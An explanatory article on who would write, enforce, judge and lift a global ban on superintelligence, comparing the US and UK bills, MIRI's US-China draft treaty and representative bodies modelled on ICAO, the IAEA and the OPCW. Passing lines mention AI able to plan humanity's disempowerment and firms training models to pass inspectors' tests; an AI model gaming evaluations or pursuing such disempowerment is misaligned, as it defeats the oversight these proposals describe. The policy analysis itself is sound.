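# Who would run a global AI ban: trust, competence and legitimacy

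## The proposals for a global AI ban and the jobs someone would have to do

Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A global AI ban would be an international prohibition, temporary or indefinite, on developing superintelligence or on the training and research that lead to it. No such ban exists, but by late 2026 campaigners and legislators had drafted several versions. Each would need people to write its rules, check on laboratories, punish offenders and decide when to end the ban. People who agree that superintelligence is dangerous still disagree about who could do these jobs and whether those people should be trusted.

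The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. A text that all of them could sign was bound to omit a lot, and this one doesn't specify who would check compliance, rule on violations or declare that the ban could be lifted.

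### What a ban would cover

Legislation has to be more specific, and two national bills from 2026 draw the line in different places. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Match or exceed" is a lower bar than "much more capable". The British bill began as a draft by the campaign group ControlAI, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The test in that draft is whether a system could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, with no comparison to human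 intelligence. A very powerful hacking system with no other abilities might therefore fall under the British definition but not the American one.

Both definitions describe a finished machine, so they are little use to an official who has to prevent anyone from building one. Both bills therefore also restrict precursors. The British draft covers three kinds: resources, which must include computing capacity; skills, such as carrying out cyberattacks independently or manipulating people; and "accelerants", chiefly the automation of AI research. The American bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any of them.

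Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, objects that this last provision would outlaw systems that leading companies already run. It says that the first characteristic on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate research. The piece is hostile to the bill, but its argument rests on the sponsors' words and looks right on a plain reading. Whoever defines the precursors therefore decides whether a ban covers only hypothetical systems or also products now on sale.

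### Why chips are the usual point of control

Most proposals for enforcing a ban start from hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft international agreement in November 2025, and its *Summary* gives the typical reasoning. Software is hard to monitor because anyone can copy it and it takes up no space. The specialised chips that train AI models are expensive physical objects with a very narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A government that watches those few companies can know roughly how many chips exist and where they went. It can then require owners to keep large clusters of chips in buildings open to inspectors.

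The other half of the method is a training threshold, a cap on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. MIRI's draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025.

A cap of this kind has to be lowered over time, because better algorithms and better chips let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. MIRI accepts this and would also restrict some research. Someone would need the authority to lower the cap over the objections of companies that had planned around the old figure.

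### One accusation and six jobs

A hypothetical case shows what else a ban needs. Suppose a treaty sets a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a private laboratory in a member country rents 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 30 days. A former employee then reports that the laboratory trained a general-purpose model above the limit. The laboratory replies that it was designing proteins for new drugs under a licence, and that it stayed below the limit anyway.

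Whether the laboratory broke the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations depends on how much of its chips' capacity it used, which only its own logs can show. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ training operations a second, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds, so 1,000 chips could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. No real training run keeps its chips fully busy. If this one used 40% of their capacity, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. At 30%, it would be 0.78 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit.

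*Defining the prohibited activity.* Someone had to choose the figure of 10²⁴ and decide what counts towards it, including whether to count a month of failed trial runs or the computation that went into a model the laboratory downloaded as its starting point. Where the rules don't cover a case, the inspector ends up making the law. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary fills in most such details by regulation. Most of those regulations take effect unless Parliament objects, but those adding new precursor skills and accelerants need a vote in favour.

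*Licensing exceptions.* A ban with no exceptions would stop a lot of useful medicine, so MIRI's draft allows approved training runs for narrow medical or safety purposes. In the invented case, someone must have issued the protein licence, and someone must now decide whether the laboratory kept to it. The Sanders and Casar bill would also require companies developing advanced AI short of superintelligence to submit plans to officials before development and get their final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A licensing official sees every applicant's trade secrets and can give one company a long lead over another.

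Inspectors would check that parties are keeping the agreement, which is called verification in arms control. They need a right to enter the data centre and enough skill to notice a doctored log. ControlAI's draft would let an inspector enter business premises, demand records, operate the AI system, and forbid the company to watch or record the tests, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But those powers would apply only in Britain. In the invented case, the inspectors come from abroad, and a government that is proud of its laboratory, or that secretly commissioned the training run, may find reasons to delay their entry.

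*Judging violations.* Suppose the logs point to 41%, but three days are missing. Someone would have to decide whether the gap counts against the laboratory. British criminal courts have settled rules about burdens of proof for such questions, but no international court has jurisdiction over training runs. Some decisions also can't wait for a verdict, since the model might be finished by then. ControlAI's draft would therefore let the Home Secretary issue a suspension notice on a reasonable belief that a breach is likely and that the activity could contribute to superintelligence. A separate emergency direction would apply even to a firm that had broken no rule, for up to six months at a time, with a statement to Parliament at each renewal. The draft has no appeal procedure of its own for either measure, so a firm that objected would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

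Someone would have to punish violators, and the proposed penalties are heavy. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. ControlAI's draft allows sentences of up to life imprisonment and company fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. These penalties depend on the offender's own government being willing to prosecute. If the host government shields the laboratory, punishment would fall to other states, through trade sanctions or, as a last resort, force. Someone would need the authority to order those measures, and other states would have to regard the order as lawful.

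*Lifting the ban.* Years later, the laboratory's lawyers might argue that researchers have solved the safety problem and the treaty is no longer needed. Somebody would have to apply the lifting condition, which is the test that must be met before a ban is relaxed or ended. ControlAI's draft has no expiry clause, so the British prohibition would last until Parliament repealed it. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and add a temporary pause on other advanced AI. That pause would end once a new federal agency is running and has written its rules, which gives the agency much control over the date.

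One office can hold several of these jobs. In the British draft, the Home Secretary would define precursors, authorise inspections, suspend work and negotiate the treaty, leaving mainly convictions to the courts and repeal to Parliament. This would allow quick decisions, but one incompetent or partisan Home Secretary could undermine most of the system.

### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

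The Sanders and Casar bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, and work with the State Department towards international agreements. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the Associated Press reported that some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

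In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill", narrower than the existing one, against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought some Republicans might support it. Days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. A narrower bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason pointed out that the existing bill uses the phrase once and doesn't define it.

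In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, they asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global treaty. The government declined to support the bill but was open to narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The second reading was due on 13 November. Without government support the bill's prospects are poor. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

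The subject has nonetheless kept coming up in Parliament. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported on 26 October that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would press ministers that evening to restrict superintelligence and pursue an international agreement. Three weeks later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate that Lake would lead.

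A global ban would depend heavily on the US and Chinese governments. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington the same week, Roll Call reported. But the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

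The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump afterwards spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without describing any, while China's account was that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Neither government has announced a limit on training runs or an inspectorate to check one, though an incident channel is useful and a real ban might well grow out of it.

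### Nobody holds the mandate

In December 2026, no body has the mandate to run a global ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material and has no authority over computer chips. The UN Security Council could in principle order states to act, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto an order. National regulators are not much further along. Sobel, who also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in September that no country has an approach to AI law and regulation that is "fit for purpose" (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). He wants new legislation, so he has an interest in making this claim.

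If a crisis came soon, the six jobs would therefore fall to an ad hoc actor, meaning a person, firm, agency or group of states that takes on stopping AI development without a standing mandate or settled procedures. In the invented case, two presidents might agree by phone that the laboratory must shut down, and send someone to make sure it does. A standing institution, such as the IAEA, has a legal mandate, permanent staff, a budget and fixed rules for making decisions. Its inspectors would arrive with a known list of powers, and the laboratory would know where to file a complaint.

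The difference is partly in timing. The Sanders and Casar bill would eventually create a permanent department, but its pause on advanced AI would begin before that department exists. Until then, other officials would presumably have to enforce the pause with whatever staff they could find.

People who doubt that anyone could run a ban usually have one of three worries, and often don't distinguish between them. One is that incompetent inspectors might misread the logs and close down a drug project or let a dangerous training run go ahead.

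Officials could also fail out of self-interest. They might understand the logs but clear the laboratory anyway because it belongs to a powerful member state. That would be capture, in which a state, firm or group steers a public body towards its own interests. They might also use their powers to inspect things unrelated to superintelligence. That would be scope expansion, in which a regulator's reach grows beyond the activities it was set up to control. Institutional trust is the expectation that a body will do its job competently and not use its powers for other ends.

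The third worry is legitimacy, which would remain even if every inspector were competent and honest. The laboratory's government might accept that the count was correct and still ask why it should obey a limit that other countries set. Normative legitimacy is the right to rule. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those ruled that a body has that right, and a body can have either without the other.

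The worries call for different remedies, which can conflict. Better pay and training would reduce incompetence but not capture. Giving many more countries a vote might persuade the laboratory's government to comply, but it would slow the decision whether to stop a training run that lasts only 30 days.

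## The case for a ban governed by the United States and China

MIRI's draft agreement would let any state join, but only the United States and China would vote. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of its fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They defend the two-country arrangement on practical grounds, without claiming that these governments deserve to run AI, and they assume throughout that the two won't trust each other.

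### Why two countries

Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone wouldn't achieve much, because the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but left everyone else alone, the next developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. So both countries need to agree to the ban and then press it on everyone else. Scher and colleagues think the two have enough combined influence to do so.

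They keep the number of decision-makers small so that the thresholds can change at short notice, since fewer governments have to agree to each change.

Neither government would trust an international agency to confirm that its rival had stopped, so the draft lets each do its own checking and requires the agency to share everything it learns with them. Both have intelligence services that could look for large data centres, and the commentary suggests that these services could probably find one with the capacity of only 10,000 H100 chips.

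Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave a similar account in a 2026 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* He wants the two governments to agree first and then bring in their allies. He wouldn't rely on a pact between AI companies, partly because competition law might treat an agreement to hold back a technology as collusion. He made only modest claims for the draft, saying that MIRI's governance team has six members and that a real treaty would need experienced negotiators. He sees such a treaty as a stopgap for something like 10 or 20 years.

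### The limits on training and chips

The agreement sorts training runs by the computation they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from a US and a Chinese inspector |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |

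The last row covers models trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and anyone can download some of them. Nobody could stop people from running downloaded copies, but inspectors might stop them from improving those copies much.

Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover university laboratories but hardly any hobbyists. Running at half capacity with low-precision arithmetic, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the limit above which training must be reported, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the limit above which it is banned. A cheat with a hidden cluster of this size could therefore easily evade the reporting rule, but would have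 to stay hidden for about two years to break the ban.

Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they deliberately set the ceiling low. Yet under Article II, anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a laboratory intended, but a company that trained a translation model slightly over the limit would be in the same legal position as one trying to build a superintelligence.

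### The Council and the technical body

Article III creates an Executive Council whose founding members are the United States and China. MIRI describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two. The Council sets policy and the budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Every new decision needs consensus, so if the two disagree, the existing rule stands.

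The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the daily work under the Council. Its staff track chips, check what the chips are doing, test new models and keep a list of permitted training methods. They also decide which AI research is too dangerous to allow. Each Council member can veto any CTB decision.

The CTB is run by a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall. A recall is a new decision, so it would presumably need both governments' agreement. One government therefore couldn't dismiss a Director-General who had ruled against it, though it could refuse a second term. Article III has no provision for a vacancy, so a government that wanted a weak CTB could keep the post empty by rejecting every candidate. It could also block the budget, which the Council's members fund and must both approve.

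Article IV gives the two countries more direct control. Before anyone starts a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, their government must report it to the CTB and provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. Once training begins, the CTB can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model behaves worryingly.

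In the earlier case of the protein laboratory, the inspectors arrived after the event and had to reconstruct the run from incomplete logs. Under Article IV, they would have seen the code before the run started. The drawback is that a company in Brazil, for example, would have to open its most valuable work to officials from two foreign powers. The inspectors can't carry data away, but the CTB must tell Washington and Beijing what it knows about every declared run.

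### An emergency change

Suppose the CTB tests a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and finds it far better at AI research than anyone expected. The Director-General thinks waiting for the Council would be dangerous, so she lowers the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Article III lets her do this immediately when inaction poses a security risk, and the new ceiling binds every party that day.

An Indian company has used 3 × 10²³ of the 6 × 10²³ FLOP it planned for a run that both inspectors approved in January. The company has done nothing wrong, but India must now make it stop. If it carried on, Article II would treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence.

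The emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. American officials might want to keep the lower ceiling while Chinese officials oppose it, either because they think the test result was a fluke or because a Chinese company wants to train at 5 × 10²³. The Chinese officials can wait, without giving a reason, until the thirty days run out and the ceiling returns to 10²⁴. The United States could do the same if the positions were reversed. India has no vote on the change or on whether it lapses.

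It's less clear whether China could have cancelled the change on the first day. Each Council member can veto the CTB's decisions, but in an article about countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes emergency changes as lasting thirty days "unless the Council objects". A real treaty would have to settle this, because a developer can finish a dangerous training run in thirty days.

The American government could still get most of what it wanted. Any new run above 10²² FLOP needs an American signature, so the government could tell its inspectors to refuse every new run above 2 × 10²³ FLOP, anywhere in the world. China has the same power, so in practice the ceiling for new runs would be whatever the more cautious government preferred at the time. That is reassuring to anyone whose main fear is superintelligence. But an inspector could also refuse a run because it threatened a company in the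 inspector's own country, and Article IV doesn't require inspectors to justify a refusal.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same thresholds and the same thirty-day power, but its council has 15 members and decides most things by majority, so neither China nor the United States alone could let the lower ceiling lapse.

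### Disputes, force and withdrawal

Under Article XI, a government that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the offender give up chips.

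This procedure could work well against most countries, but it has a serious gap when applied to the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Council, and nothing in the draft requires an accused member to abstain. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, or a finding that it had broken the agreement.

The draft's answer is independent verification. Article X commits both countries to using their own satellites and spies to check compliance, and forbids all parties to interfere with such checks. It also provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Declared data centres would be monitored continuously, so a challenge inspection matters mainly for undeclared ones. If American intelligence found signs of a hidden data centre and China refused an inspection, American officials would learn something from the refusal and would then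 have to decide how to respond.

Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, it must try measures such as sanctions first. It must name its target publicly and explain what would make it end the operation, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. It doesn't need the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the attacker is one of the two members, it could block any criticism.

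Scher and colleagues defend this article by arguing that frightened states would use force anyway, and that clear rules would deter cheating and limit abuse. They cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run isn't one in any ordinary sense.

The threat of a strike is credible against a small country. But between the United States and China, Article XII amounts to a promise that neither will retaliate if the other bombs its data centres in a measured way. It's hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise.

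A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or destroy them. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers can fail, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If the United States or China left, nobody could realistically make it ship its chips abroad. The commentary mentions stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters.

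### States with duties but no vote

All other members would have the same duties as the two on the Council. They would have to find and register their large clusters within 120 days, and afterwards get approval each time they moved AI chips. Each would also have to set up an agency to police AI research at home.

The Council would also take over many commercial decisions. If the Dutch firm ASML wanted to sell a lithography machine to a factory in Japan, both the United States and China would have to agree. The two countries could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips and amend the agreement itself. An amendment would take effect when both accepted it, and the other members would receive an explanation.

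These members would have some voice, though the Council could ignore nearly all of what they said. They could propose amendments, report suspicions, request inspections and attend a review conference every three years. Each would have a representative in the CTB division that defines restricted research, and the Council might invite a few members to its debates.

Other countries would also have a strong reason to join. Those outside the agreement could expect the coalition to refuse to sell them AI chips, so a government would have to choose between joining without a vote and running its AI industry on ageing hardware. Scher and colleagues recognise that powerful states won't accept joining without a vote unless it suits them. They leave Council seats open to negotiation and suggest that states with leverage over AI development might get one. But once the agreement was in force, adding a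 Council member would need the consent of both the United States and China.

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is the hardest case because China claims it as a province. The commentary notes that Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites, through an arrangement that includes the United States, even though it isn't a party to the NPT. This precedent is limited because China has no veto over the IAEA, while the body monitoring Taiwan's chip factories under the MIRI agreement would answer to a council on which Beijing had half the votes.

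Under a proposal eva b posted on the forum LessWrong, middle powers would form the coalition instead of the United States and China. They would use trade restrictions to press all countries, including those two, to join a verification system like MIRI's. This would give smaller states the initiative, but they would have to put pressure on the two countries best able to resist it.

### Whether the coalition needs everyone

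Any coalition faces the risk that a country outside it will build superintelligence. MIRI accepts that one reckless project would defeat the effort, and that a partial ban could make matters worse because cautious countries would slow down while others carried on.

MIRI's proposal relies on control of chips to restrain countries outside the coalition. If the United States, China and their close allies were members, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Any chips they rented inside the coalition would be monitored. Members would forbid their citizens to help prohibited research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The proposal also includes some rewards for joining, including access to supervised computing and financial help for poorer countries.

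The argument is sound for large training runs, but it requires more members than the phrase "US-China agreement" suggests. Every country with a large stock of advanced chips would have to join, along with the Netherlands and, in some form, Taiwan. MIRI's case is therefore that the coalition can work with only the United States and China voting, and without a few poorly equipped countries as members.

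The nuclear record only partly supports this. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's programme as examples of how to treat holdouts. But North Korea still got nuclear weapons, as did India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI believes it wouldn't survive a single failure with superintelligence, so slowing most countries down isn't enough by MIRI's own standard.

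On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that few countries would want to stay outside a ban, because no government would race to build something it expected to kill its own people (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*). They concede that a leader might gamble if he saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. The major powers would then have to convince him that they would use force. So the coalition's members would need to agree on the danger and also deter leaders who didn't share that belief.

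### Whether this gives governments too much power

On the same website, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* answers that the power to ban dangerous technology "is already vested in governments". They have banned chemical weapons and restricted nuclear technology, and those treaties didn't produce totalitarian states. One more ban would matter a great deal to the AI industry and very little to most people. Governments would have to obey the ban too, so they wouldn't be taking superintelligence from companies to build it themselves.

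This is a good answer to the worry about how governments would treat their own citizens, at least while advanced training needs huge numbers of chips. But according to the website, enforcement might have to be more intrusive if people could one day do such training on a laptop.

The case for a ban governed by the United States and China doesn't resolve an Indian or Brazilian official's objections to the MIRI agreement. India's government can already ban a training run in India, but the US and Chinese governments can't. The agreement would give them both that power.

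### Deadlock and collusion

The two governments might also use their vetoes badly. They are rivals, and a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could easily spill into the Council. Either could then hold up the budget, leave the CTB without a head and let every emergency change lapse.

The best reply is that most of the ban would survive a deadlock. The ceilings and the chip registers would stay in force without a new vote. Scher and colleagues point out that a government under pressure to weaken the rules couldn't do so alone. The two-signature rule would also still apply, so the more cautious government could refuse any new run above 10²² FLOP.

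But a frozen rule gets weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵. A December 2025 post by MIRI suggested that developers who are catching up might cut the computation they need by as much as 60-fold in a year. At that rate, one year of deadlock would weaken the rule more than three years at the older rate. The agreement's limits on research should slow this down, but deadlock would also stop the Council from updating those limits. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no inspector's signature, so the two-signature rule would not cover improvements there.

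MIRI also replies that rivals cooperate when they are frightened enough. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and Britain and the United States fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan.

These cases show that deep hostility needn't prevent cooperation. But each alliance faced an obvious enemy, and MIRI concedes that the danger from superintelligence may not look clear or external. The alliances also broke up once the threat had passed, and the Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat. An AI ban might have to last for decades, and if it worked, the threat would seem less real every year. The same article describes a ban that starts when one of the two governments is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and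 the other only has enough doubt to hesitate. The less convinced government would then have a veto from the start.

The two countries could first practise cooperating on smaller steps. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with joint declarations, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and then binding limits. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. MIRI has also compiled official Chinese statements, made since 2017, that express willingness to engage on global AI governance. These signs are encouraging, but they fall far short of letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

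The opposite danger is that the two would cooperate at other countries' expense. Together they could grant their own projects exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP and refuse everyone else's. They could keep other countries short of chips and then rewrite the agreement to make all this lawful. They would see the code and data reports of every serious competitor. The ban on superintelligence would apply to them as well, but only they would judge whether they had broken it.

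Distrust gives some protection against the worst case, in which the two governments build superintelligence together. Each would have to trust the other not to seize control of the result, and both would have to lose the fear of the technology that led them to negotiate.

The United States and China would need much less trust to quietly agree to divide the AI industry between them, and both would profit. The Netherlands and Taiwan could bargain for safeguards before the agreement began, because the coalition couldn't control chips without them. Members would have much less leverage later, since any member that left would first have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

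## The case for a ban run by a broadly representative treaty body

The MIRI agreement would bind India and Brazil without giving either a vote. People who dislike this but still want strict global limits on AI usually propose a treaty with the same rules for every country, run by a body in which most states have a voice. None of their proposals is as detailed as MIRI's, so the best guide to how such a body might work is the record of the bodies that already oversee nuclear material, chemical weapons and air travel.

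### Who has proposed it

Two of the best-qualified advocates are Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson had argued for broad participation two years earlier, in a statement for The Elders, a group of retired leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. After a summit in Seoul produced mostly voluntary promises, she objected to leaving AI safety to voluntary deals between companies and "a small number of nations". She wanted binding rules agreed by the whole world.

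She and Üzümcü signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system may do or be used for, but with less than a month left, they have not done so.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, goes further and wants a full prohibition. His article for the magazine Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. Members would each police their own territory and respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti argues that no country gains if anyone, itself included, builds something that could overpower its security forces. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends that Britain also start with a domestic ban and then pursue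 an international agreement.

Miotti doesn't say who would head the effort or how members would vote. His plan would suit a broad treaty body, but a club of chip-making countries could carry it out too.

He had been more specific in 2023, when he co-wrote a draft treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI later used. All members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, so it could start small and grow. But the draft left the inspecting agency to later negotiations, and it sent suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

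### What governments said in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The initiative closest to a broad treaty body came from Finland and Norway. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

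A body that convenes states is much weaker than one that can stop a training run, but it would still be a standing institution, and governments could give it more powers later. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands signed, but no permanent member of the Security Council did.

Those five disagreed openly when the Council discussed AI on 23 September. France, which had called the meeting, wanted states to write rules together within the UN, while Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Britain hoped for a single set of global safety standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected both a pause and any "new global governance structure", as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques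 that force other countries to take sides. His objection favours a broad body over a two-country council, but it doesn't mean China would accept inspectors.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the same meeting that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with systems for verifying what AI models can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The follow-up so far has taken a similar approach. The first commitment in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, is to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks.

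### Three models for the institution

The General Assembly can set up a panel or a forum by resolution, as it did with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July.

Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described two days of discussion among governments, companies, academics and campaigners. A resolution of that kind can't oblige a state to admit inspectors, so a ban would need a treaty whichever model it followed.

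Governments could set up a UN specialised agency, which has its own treaty and members but is part of the UN system. The International Civil Aviation Organization is a useful example because it writes technical rules for a global industry. Or they could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is independent but reports to the UN, or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which exists to run a single treaty.

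| | ICAO | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | A council of 36 states | A board of 35 states, with the approval of all members | All members, on the advice of a council of 41 states |
| Who votes | All members elect the council, which adopts standards by two-thirds | All members elect most of the board, which decides most matters by simple majority | All members, by two-thirds if they can't reach consensus; they also elect the council |
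| Who pays | Members, according to wealth and air traffic | Members, mainly according to wealth, plus voluntary gifts | Members, mainly according to wealth |
| If a permanent Security Council member is accused | The council can rule against it, and it can appeal to the International Court of Justice | The board can report it to the Security Council, where it has a veto | Members can order an inspection, suspend its rights and recommend sanctions |

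ICAO has ruled against a permanent member of the UN Security Council. In 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. ICAO's rules bar council members from voting on their own disputes, and in May 2025 the council found Russia responsible. But the case took three years, and Russia appealed. ICAO also lets a government opt out of a technical standard by giving notice that its own practice differs. Opt-outs are tolerable for runway markings, but a country that could opt out of a training threshold would not be bound by the ban.

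The IAEA has inspectors and a quicker way of making decisions. Each outgoing board gives 13 seats on the next board to states with advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency could likewise guarantee seats to the United States and China without giving either a veto. The IAEA's board can also criticise a great power. In March 2022, despite Russian and Chinese opposition, it deplored Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear sites.

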